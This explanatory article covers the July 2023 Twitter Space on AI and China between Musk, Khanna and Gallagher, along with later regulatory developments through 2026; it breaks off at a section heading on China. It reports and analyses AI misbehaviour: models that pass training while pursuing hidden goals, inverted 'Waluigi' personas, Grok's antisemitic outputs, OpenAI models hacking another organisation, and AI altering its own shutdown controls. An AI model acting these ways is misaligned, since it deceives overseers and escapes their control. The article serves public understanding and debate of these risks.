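# Elon Musk, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher on AI and China: the Twitter Space of 12 July 2023

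## The conversation, the speakers and the surviving record

On Wednesday 12 July 2023, Elon Musk and two members of the US House of Representatives, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in a Twitter Space, a live audio broadcast in which a few invited speakers talk and any user can listen. Musk owned Twitter and renamed it X later that month. Khanna is a Democrat from California, and Gallagher was then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin. The three talked about machines that might surpass human beings, how the United States should regulate AI, and whether China would join international rules. Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, the same day.

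The broadcast was due to start at 7 pm New York time. Wasson and Cohen reported in a preview for Bloomberg that Khanna expected it to last about 45 minutes. It ran longer. *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, a report by the business channel CNBC published by NBC San Diego, describes an hour-long discussion, and the broadcaster NTD put it at nearly 60 minutes.

By the next day, 370,000 users had "tuned in" and the event had drawn more than 2.8 million "engagements", Dylan Butts reported in the South China Morning Post article *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*. Neither number measures the live audience. Twitter's "tuned in" count included people who played a recording afterwards, and it could be far higher than the number listening at any one moment. When Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, announced his presidential campaign in a Space in May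 2023, the count reached 3.3 million although the audience had peaked at 300,000, Mediaite reported. Hosts could see separate figures for live listeners and replays, but the public total combined them, according to Social Media Today. At most 370,000 people therefore heard the conversation live, and the number may have been much smaller.

### The three speakers

Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he owned the platform on which the conversation took place. He had co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter supporting a pause in AI development. He had visited China about six weeks before the broadcast. Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, so he had business reasons to care about relations with Beijing. He raised the point himself, admitting to "some vested interests" in China.

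Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley. He sat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and was the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of an Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and information technology. According to his office's *Khanna to Be Ranking Member of the House Armed Services Subcommittee* (2023), he warned that adversaries were advancing in AI for their defence systems, and he hoped to use the subcommittee post to make it easier for the Department of Defense to buy commercial technology. He was more willing than most of his colleagues to talk to China. He said in 2023 that he would be open to travelling there, and in 2024 he was the only member of the Select Committee to vote against a bill forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats*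 (2026).

Gallagher chaired both bodies, so the two congressmen already worked together on both military technology and China. He was the first chairman of the Select Committee, which the House set up in 2023 to examine strategic competition with the CCP. *Mike Gallagher*, a biography on the US Export-Import Bank's website, records that he served seven years on active duty as a Marine Corps intelligence officer and has a doctorate in international relations. He left Congress in 2024 and now heads the defence business of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

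Each congressman explained beforehand why he was taking part. Gallagher told Bloomberg that Musk was "the most prominent name associated with the AI pausers", the people who feared an existential risk and wanted to stop. Gallagher did not support a pause, and said the consensus in Congress was that "we sort of practically can't pause", but he thought it made sense to engage Musk's camp thoughtfully.

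Khanna's reasons were more general. He said that he had known Musk for years and that they would examine AI's "potential benefits and downsides". According to The Hill's *Gallagher, Khanna to talk AI with Musk*, he had used an interview in April to urge Democrats to keep engaging Musk even where they disagreed with him, and to call for rules that would prevent harmful uses of AI without stifling innovation. By June 2026, however, Musk had called for Khanna's imprisonment, as the economist Paul Krugman (2026) noted in *Catching Up With Ro Khanna*.

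### The pause letter and its vocabulary

The "pausers" took their name from an open letter of March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's thousands of signatories asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. (A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own.) They wanted developers to use the time to agree on "shared safety protocols", and governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop voluntarily. The letter had no legal force, and the leading laboratories went on training larger models.

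Worry about AI systems that did not yet exist prompted the letter, and the July conversation used two main terms for such systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Musk preferred "digital superintelligence", which he defined as an AI "smarter than any human at anything". This is a higher bar than AGI, because a system could do most jobs as well as a competent professional and still be worse than the best human specialist in each field. Musk said a digital superintelligence need not be smarter than all of humanity combined, particularly as people already use computers and phones that extend what they can do.

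In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The latter includes a future in which people survive but can no longer correct or switch off AI systems. Musk used looser language. He called AI "a civilisational risk" and told the congressmen that people had to worry about a "Terminator future" in order to avoid one, referring to the films about a war between humans and machines.

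### Washington in the summer of 2023

Congress had passed no general law on AI and was still mostly gathering information. Senators held a closed-door briefing with national security officials around the time of the broadcast. In September, more than 20 technology and civil society leaders, including Musk, attended another private session, the Senate's AI Insight Forum. Anna Edgerton reported for Bloomberg that Musk described AI there as a double-edged sword (*Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, 2023).

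In a separate Bloomberg report on the July conversation, Edgerton observed that competition with China had become one of the main arguments for pressing ahead with AI, even as some of the field's early investors and inventors urged caution. In 2022, the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train AI systems, citing national security. A legislator in Gallagher's position would have found it hard to consider slowing AI down without also considering who would get ahead in the meantime.

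### What survives of the conversation

No recording or full transcript of the 12 July Space appears to be publicly available. According to X's *How to host a Space*, the host chooses whether to record and can delete the recording afterwards. The Hill named Musk as the host. Somebody evidently had access to the audio or a transcript in the following days, because *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten on 17 July 2023, quotes Musk at greater length than the news reports do.

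The surviving record is mostly journalism. Besides the CNBC, Bloomberg, South China Morning Post and NTD reports, The Washington Times (2023) published one, and the South African site TechCentral carried one from the news agency Reuters. NTD took its text from The Epoch Times, its sister newspaper.

| Report | Opening subject | Notable material |
|---|---|---|
| NBC San Diego, from CNBC | Musk's motives for founding xAI | The fullest quotation of Musk, including his definition of digital superintelligence |
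| Edgerton, for Bloomberg | Musk's belief that China is "on Team Humanity" | Gallagher's retort, and the closing remarks |
| TechCentral, from Reuters | China's interest in an international framework | A reply from the Chinese foreign ministry, but no quotation from either congressman |
| The Washington Times | Musk's optimism about China | Khanna's question to Musk about China, and Gallagher's answer to Musk |
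| Butts, for the South China Morning Post | Musk calling himself "kind of pro-China" | The audience figures |
| NTD, from The Epoch Times | The event and the launch of xAI | Khanna and Gallagher on a possible regulator |

Four of the six reports opened with China, which is understandable because Musk, a billionaire with a factory in Shanghai, was vouching for Beijing to the chairman of the China committee. But that emphasis may give the wrong impression of how the hour was spent. NTD had good reason to play up the quarrel over the CCP, yet it described the discussion as predominantly about AI safety. CNBC's reporter wrote that the speakers spent a significant part of it on China and Taiwan. Both descriptions can be true, and without the audio nobody can say how much time each subject took.

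The quotations do not always agree either, and in two places the difference changes the meaning. In The Washington Times, Musk prefaces his claim about China's interest in a framework with "My understanding from the conversations that I had in China". Reuters starts its quotation later, at "China is definitely interested", so the qualification appears only in the reporter's paraphrase. On Taiwan, CNBC quotes Musk as "certainly hopeful" that good relations will follow once the two sides have resolved the question. NTD quotes him as "certainly positive", which makes the remark a prediction rather than a hope. Bloomberg also uses "hopeful" in its paraphrase, and CNBC's wording is probably correct. Agreement between outlets is not always independent confirmation. Bloomberg and The Washington Times both report that Gallagher placed the CCP on "team genocidal communism", but the newspaper acknowledged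 drawing partly on wire service reports.

Some of Musk's remarks are hard to date because he held a second Space on 14 July, with the founding team of xAI, about the company. A forum thread, *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, preserves a summary and a transcription of it. Musk covered many of the same topics there, including an AI built to be curious, the CCP's fear of a superintelligence, and the advice that regulators should begin with "insight". Neither congressman appears in the summary. Alexander's essay openly combines the two events, attributing one long passage to the discussion and "a later followup". Remarks in that passage can be dated securely to the first Space if CNBC or another report from 12 or 13 July also carries them, but those found only there could come from either event.

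The Washington Times also wrongly called Khanna the top-ranking Democrat on the Select Committee, whereas Bloomberg correctly called him a member. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois held the senior post in 2023. Gallagher welcomed him to it on 1 February in a statement reproduced in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2023), and Bochen Han's *11 Democrats named to US-China competition panel* named Khanna among the other members. Krishnamoorthi kept the position for three years, according to *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee* (2026), from Hakeem Jeffries's office. When he stepped down in January 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Khanna was about to succeed him. In its earlier mistake, the newspaper may have confused the Select Committee with the Armed Services subcommittee, where Khanna was Gallagher's counterpart.

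Less survives about Khanna than about any other speaker. CNBC, Bloomberg and Reuters name him but quote nothing he said during the broadcast. The Washington Times paraphrases a single question. NTD is the only one of these five outlets to describe his views on regulation. It reports that he favoured an agency or an expert commission, but directly quotes only his remark that Congress "lacks the knowledge". Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans, founded both NTD and The Epoch Times, and the two outlets are openly hostile to the CCP. That hostility is a reason to treat their China coverage with care, but it gives them no obvious motive to distort the views of Khanna, a California Democrat, on an American regulator.

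Careless reporting is the greater worry. NTD's article misspells Taiwan inside a quotation. It also says Gallagher "disagreed" with Khanna about an agency, but its quotations from him are about a law that might be "outdated very quickly" and the need for a "dynamic regulatory model". Someone with that view could still want an agency, since an agency can revise its rules faster than Congress can pass a new statute. Khanna's support for a regulator is therefore plausible but thinly documented, and the disagreement between the two congressmen may partly reflect the reporter's summary.

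## Superintelligence and whether AI can be paused

Gallagher had come to engage the best-known of the "AI pausers", but Musk said near the start of the conversation that a pause did not seem realistic, though he would "press pause" on "really advanced AI, digital superintelligence" if he could, according to NBC San Diego. A month earlier, Musk had said he never expected much from the open letter calling for a pause that he signed in March, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023).

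His alternative was to build a safer AI himself. He explained why most fully on 14 July, in the second Twitter Space, with xAI's founding team. According to a machine-made transcript on Readwise, he said that AGI was going to happen and that one could either "be a spectator or a participant". He said that spectators could do little to influence the outcome, but that participating made it possible to offer an alternative to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

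The new company's website gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", according to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*. It had twelve early staff including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind, McBride and Metz (2023) wrote in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*. Musk also wanted to avoid a "unipolar" future in which one company dominated AI, as Shin (2023) noted in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*

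The weak step in this reasoning is from "nobody can stop this" to "I should join in", because another well-funded competitor adds to the pressure that makes a pause unrealistic. Musk's own later account supports this objection. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he recalled that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and that the founders of Anthropic, another leading AI company, had later come out of it. He said the effect was to speed AI up, which "wasn't really my intention".

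On 14 July, Musk said that an extra six or twelve months would probably be worthwhile if it made AGI safe, but he doubted that everyone would agree to such a delay. The March letter had proposed a delay of roughly that length.

Gallagher also thought a pause impractical, as he had told Bloomberg before the event. But while Musk feared that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence, Gallagher feared what hostile governments, above all China's, might do in the near term with AI they did control. On Gallagher's view, a pause that binds only American companies would give China the lead, but on Musk's, the first country to build superintelligence may gain very little because it too could lose control of it.

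### A forecast of five or six years

Musk said he "would be surprised if there is not digital superintelligence" in roughly five or six years (2028 or 2029). Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years* reports that Khanna said he had not realised it would happen so quickly. No report of the broadcast gives Khanna's view on extinction or on a pause.

Musk's forecast was for a system better than any one human, and he set no date for one better than all humans together. Two days later, he gave almost the same date, 2029 give or take a year, for AGI, which is supposed to be easier to achieve. He may have expected machines to go from matching people to surpassing them within months, but he was more likely using the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely.

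Musk said on 14 July that nothing should count as AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental problem, as people have done many times. He called this "one key threshold", so there may be others.

Musk thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, though the chance of a bad one was "not 0%". Edgerton reported that all three speakers ended by affirming that the worst case was unlikely. Musk added that the question kept him up at night and might be "the hardest problem we've ever faced".

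The three men could have agreed that the worst case was "unlikely" while holding odds fifty times apart, since the word fits all of the following estimates. That same month the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #15* summarised a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks. The median AI expert gave a 3.9 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The Economist's interviewer later reminded Musk that in 2025 he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

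### The maximally curious AI

Musk wanted to "grow an AI in a good way", by which he meant training it to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". On 14 July he described truth-seeking as reducing the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is actually true, even if the error never reaches zero. He expected an AI trying to understand the universe to preserve humanity without any instruction to protect people, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". He argued that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than humanity, and that Mars was much less interesting than "Earth with humans on it".

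He preferred this to "trying to explicitly program morality into AI" because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because of what he called the "inversion problem", in which an AI's morality flips into its opposite. This is popularly known as the Waluigi effect, after the nasty counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. CMSWire quotes Musk on 14 July: "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time." The idea is that a model trained to play a good character also learns, in some detail, what the opposite character would be like, so a small push may be enough to make it switch to the opposite character.

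Musk thought truth was immune to the Waluigi effect because physics is true and there is no such thing as "not physics". That is a fair point about facts, but an AI's disposition to seek facts or report them honestly can still flip, and an AI that knows a lot of physics is well placed to mislead people about it. Scott Alexander made a similar objection in his July 2023 reply on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that if the effect were real, a curious AI could turn into one that loved boring moon rocks and sterilised the Earth. He also doubted that the effect was common, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism and he had never seen it flip and praise Hitler.

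Musk's other illustration was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving orders to bring them to a monolith without telling them about it. Musk drew the lesson that nobody should force an AI to lie. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) instead interprets the story as HAL delivering what its makers had asked for rather than what they wanted. If he is right, an order to be curious carries the same risk as any other order.

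### Would curiosity protect people?

Alexander argued against Musk's plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, but he liked parts of it. He agreed that programming one culture's morality into an AI "feels creepy" and worried that it could end moral progress. He called understanding the universe an admirable goal, provided it was not the whole safety strategy, and acknowledged that Musk might have described only a first draft. His essay quotes from both July broadcasts, but his objections apply equally to the version Musk gave the congressmen.

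His best-known objection is that curiosity does not imply care. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might study flourishing people for a while and then move on, as researchers who built colonies of contented rats later went back to less pleasant experiments. It might also decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest was more efficient than leaving society intact. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter repeated the fruit fly example to make the same point, even though xAI's website listed the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser.

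This objection seems right. People are more interesting than bare rock, the comparison Musk chose, but a superintelligence could turn the same matter and energy into many other things, and his argument requires humanity to be more interesting than all of them. Musk tried to address this problem in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, and that robots would be less interesting because they are all the same. Mowshowitz replied that an AI could make its robots different from one another, and that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

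Alexander also doubted that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Developers steer models largely through reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. Many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a model may pass every test without having the goal its developers intended. He imagined an AI that explores jungles and distant moons throughout its training and seems curious, but whose learned goal is certainty about every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, this AI would destroy the solar system, because it could be completely certain about an empty one.

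Alexander accepted that every AI company faces this difficulty, but he thought xAI had made it worse for itself. Companies can give an obedient model office work and find its faults while the stakes are low, but he could not see what office work a maximally curious model would do. xAI later released Grok, a fairly conventional chatbot, which weakens this objection but also means that xAI has not yet tried the plan as Musk described it.

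Alexander's last argument was that obedience would let people change course. If Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. If he made it curious from the start, he couldn't order it to stop. Alexander therefore wanted developers to work on obedience first and argue about ultimate goals later. But an AI that reliably follows orders will also follow a dictator's, which was the danger that worried Gallagher. Alexander answered that many people and governments would each have their own AI and would keep one another in check, much as they do today.

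Musk's later remarks challenge the assumption behind this argument. He told Patel it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over machines with vastly more intelligence than people. If he is right, people could not stop such an AI whatever goal it began with, and obedience would lose its main advantage. But Alexander's doubts about installing goals would then matter far more, because developers would have only one chance to get the goal right. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejected the choice, saying that people could still call for an international ban on superintelligence.

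Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached similar conclusions in 2025. They criticise Musk's plan in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argue that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, so training a model to seek truth will not make it robustly care about truth. Even if the training worked, they say, the result would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are an inefficient way of producing truths. They agree with one of Musk's complaints, that rival companies train their models to avoid giving offence and get evasive or biased answers as a result.

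### Musk and Grok since 2023

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that the most important thing for AI safety was still for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that such an AI would "foster humanity". He did not think people would be in control in ten years, any more than chimpanzees are now.

His attitude to a pause has changed much more. The man who would have pressed the button in 2023 now sometimes thinks that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because the likeliest outcome is abundance for all. He also played down his part in the March letter, calling himself one of many signatories. He had shown something of this mood a year earlier, when he said that AI would "most likely" be good for people and that he hoped to witness the outcome either way, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity...*

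Musk's predicted dates have also changed. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares a forecast Musk made in April 2024 with one from August 2026, and he made others in between.

| Date of forecast | AI smarter than any one human | AI beyond all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 2028 or 2029 | No date given |
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | About 2029 |
| February 2026 | No date given | 2031 or 2032 |
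| July 2026 | No date given | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | End of 2027, for digital work only | No date given |

Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 failed, as Marcus points out, and since 2024 Musk has kept predicting that AI will overtake humanity as a whole in about five years. His forecast to the congressmen was more cautious than the one that failed, and it still has two or three years to run.

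In July 2025, Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations while under an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he tried changing its instructions, complained that the fault lay deeper in the underlying model, and then proposed to train new versions on cleaner data. The episode is awkward for both sides of the Waluigi argument, because a chatbot from the company that meant to avoid inversion had produced something very like it, and Alexander had thought such flips too rare to worry about.

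By early 2026 xAI's original safety team had left. According to Mowshowitz, Musk responded that safety teams at AI companies have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety".

This is a poor record for a company that promised a truth-seeking AI, but it is only weak evidence about what Musk told the congressmen. He predicted how a truly curious superintelligence would treat people. Grok is not a superintelligence, and nobody has shown that curiosity governs what it does. Its failures are better evidence about whether xAI can give a model the character it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that how a company trains an early AI to talk has little bearing on what a superintelligence would later pursue. If they are right, a well-behaved Grok would not have been much evidence for Musk's plan either.

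## How the United States should regulate AI

Musk told the congressmen that he had been "banging the drum on AI safety for a long time" and wanted regulation to stop companies from taking "dangerous" shortcuts, NTD reported. He did not expect xAI's example to keep the rest of the industry safe. A company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would rather go slower. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Khanna and Gallagher also accepted that AI needed some rules, but the three men had different ideas about who should make them and how.

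### Musk: insight before oversight

Musk advised policymakers to spend a few years learning about AI before moving to "oversight, with consultation with industry", according to NBC San Diego. He described the sequence in more detail that September, after the Senate's AI Insight Forum. Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* quotes him telling reporters, "It starts with insight." A group would study the situation and propose rules, industry would object, and binding rules would come last. American agencies already make regulations in roughly this way, by publishing a draft and inviting comments, but Musk wanted years of study first.

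He also suggested an industry body like the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, which runs the American film ratings. Studios are not legally required to submit films for rating, but the system works because most cinemas cooperate with it. The studios adopted it in 1968 partly to keep government censors away. AI companies could set up something similar within months, and it would draw on the people who know the models best.

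But those people would be judging their own employers' products. Musk wanted regulation because competition tempts companies to cut corners, and a voluntary body of those competitors would do little to remove that temptation. Any member that disliked a ruling could ignore it or leave. Film ratings are also easier to check, since anyone can watch the film.

The delay is a problem on Musk's own forecast, because he expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2029. If officials had studied AI until 2026 and then taken a year or two to write rules, the rules would have arrived at about the same time as superintelligence. In September 2023 he also said that "we have to be proactive rather than reactive", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Studying AI early is proactive, but it does not restrain anybody in the meantime.

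### Khanna: an expert regulator

Khanna thought Congress did not know enough about AI to oversee it. He favoured either an expert commission or a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only NTD reported this, and it did not say when the body should start work or what powers it should have. A commission might only give advice, whereas the FDA can keep a drug off the market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that FDA-style approval would make AI companies vet their systems before releasing them to the public.

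In April 2023, Khanna had expected Congress to do more of the work itself. He told Semafor that OpenAI should be transparent and report the risks it saw, and that legislators should develop a policy framework with "a group of AI leaders and ethicists" (Albergotti 2023, *Rep. Ro Khanna on AI worries*). He was worried about jobs, disinformation and cybersecurity, and especially about chatbots giving medical advice. Many of the experts he had in mind lived in his district or worked at Stanford. They would have been well informed, but a regulator that recruits from Silicon Valley may find it hard to stay independent of the companies there.

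Approval would also be harder for AI than for drugs. A drug trial tests one product for a stated use, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and its maker may have a successor ready before the regulator finishes testing it. AI Now Institute researchers point out that a new agency would need a defined jurisdiction, and that existing agencies might have to hand over some of their work. The FDA, for example, already issues guidance on AI in medical devices. If approval begins only when a company wants to release a model, it cannot prevent harm the model does during training or testing.

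Khanna and Musk agreed that there should be a regulator, but it is unclear whether they agreed on much else about it. In September 2023 Musk thought it likely that the country would "at some point" have an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or the Federal Communications Commission. Both issue licences that SpaceX needs for its rockets and satellites, so Musk may have been willing to accept a regulator with quite strong powers. They probably differed more on timing, since Musk wanted years of study first and Khanna never said, in the surviving reports, that he wanted to wait.

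### Gallagher: rules that can keep up

Gallagher doubted that an agency could keep pace with AI, and he expected even a sensible law to go out of date quickly. He saw the "core dilemma" as how to keep the rules current "without stifling innovation". This is a real problem, but he offered no detailed remedy. Reports of the broadcast give no details of who would run the dynamic process he suggested, when it would begin or what it could compel a company to do.

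Events have supported his worry about speed. A law based on Khanna's concerns in April 2023 would have covered medical chatbots but probably not self-improving AI systems, which he now wants to ban. But this is a reason to keep technical details out of the statute. Congress could leave those to an agency, or give the law an expiry date so that legislators have to revisit it.

Flexible rules can also be too loose to bind anyone, and a government can weaken them as easily as it can strengthen them. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It took effect without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

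### An illustration: Claude Mythos Preview

A later case helps to show how the three designs differ, though the comparison does not come from the three men. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Those organisations used it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

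Under Musk's design, Anthropic would have told the industry body what it had found, and the body might have recommended a restricted release. The outcome would have been much the same, since Anthropic chose to restrict the model anyway. But Epoch AI estimated that models on the ordinary trend would reach the same ability by about November, and the industry body could not have stopped a less cautious developer from releasing one to everybody.

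Under an FDA-style version of Khanna's design, Anthropic would have needed permission even for the restricted release. The regulator could have approved the model for certain users only, as the FDA limits some drugs to certified prescribers, and imposed the same conditions on Anthropic's rivals. But the regulator would have needed staff who could judge a new kind of hacking ability. A slow decision would also have kept the model from organisations trying to fix their software before attackers caught up.

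Gallagher's design is the hardest to apply because he left so much of it open. Under a dynamic process, someone with the power to tighten the rules might have done so as soon as the test results came in. If no one had that power, the decision would have stayed with Anthropic.

The government soon intervened anyway. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the Commerce Department had used export-control powers to restrict access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Congress created those powers to control exports, not to decide which AI products are safe. The department's ability to use them this way supports Gallagher's preference for flexibility, but the episode supports Khanna more. If officials will block a dangerous model even without a power suited to the purpose, companies are better off knowing in advance who decides and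 by what test.

### Khanna's bill of 2026

Khanna has since specified most of what he left vague. On 28 September 2026 he gave CNBC a summary of a planned Human Control Over AI Act, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes in detail. The bill would create a federal agency to license both the training and the deployment of the most advanced models. Independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report directly to the agency, much as federal inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches, or who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties.

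The bill would also ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own abilities without human direction, as well as models that change their own goals or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and the agency had approved the activity. Khanna would now restrict the most worrying kind of AI until somebody has shown how to do it safely, whereas Musk wanted government to study AI before restricting it.

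This is a much better design than the one Khanna offered in 2023. Licensing training covers the period before release, and resident auditors would already know a model when its maker applied for a licence. The agency could update its own rules, which partly answers Gallagher. Khanna also changed advisers. He said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety non-profits rather than on what AI executives asked for.

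The ban may be the hardest part to enforce, because companies can hand over AI research to their models gradually, and someone would have to decide how much human direction is enough. Rep. Whitesides's proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act avoids that decision for now. It would have a federal body track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own, and let federal evaluators ask companies how much of the work no human reviews. This is close to Musk's "insight", and Khanna's agency would need the same information to apply its ban.

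Khanna does not appear to have introduced the bill. Stan wrote on 29 September that Khanna planned to, and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also described the introduction as still to come. No report that he had done so had appeared by early December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so even if he introduced it promptly, it would have almost no time to pass.

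A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has got further. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another organisation's systems. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This power would apply after a danger had appeared, whereas Khanna's licences would apply before. Progressives have gone beyond Khanna's proposal with a plan to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

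### What states and the White House have done

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

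These laws rely on disclosure and audits, and a company can still release a model without a licence. The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the act covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Congress may still override state AI laws. A bipartisan June 2026 House draft would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

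The White House has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website. On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He softened in early November, when he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

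### Musk's record since 2023

Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that technology executives at the September 2023 Senate forum "loosely endorsed" government regulation without agreeing on its form. Musk called for a "referee" but thought Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate AI. According to Edgerton, he told senators behind closed doors that they should worry about "deeper AI" rather than self-driving cars. The distinction is reasonable if extinction is the concern, but it would also draw scrutiny away from Tesla, which sells driver-assistance software.

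Musk gave his clearest support for a binding law in August 2024, when he posted on X that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Many technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

By July 2026 Musk wanted rival laboratories to review one another's models before release, with government as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He suggested that the leading companies start with a call every few weeks to discuss safety. This is a more demanding version of his Motion Picture Association idea. Rivals have the skill to find faults in a model, but they also have reasons to delay a competitor or to go easy on one that will soon review them. The other companies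 declined, according to the headline of a German report from September, *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026).

On 29 September Musk joined the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI in signing an accord with Trump. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an external auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026),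 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord is close to what Musk proposed in 2023 for the early years, and outside auditors are an improvement on a body run by the companies. But the "few years" of learning he asked for have passed. By his own timetable, the government should be moving to oversight, yet he has made oversight the last resort. He may have changed his mind because he now fears AI less, or because xAI has become a large developer that any regulator would cover, but his public remarks do not show which.

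## Whether China would join international AI rules

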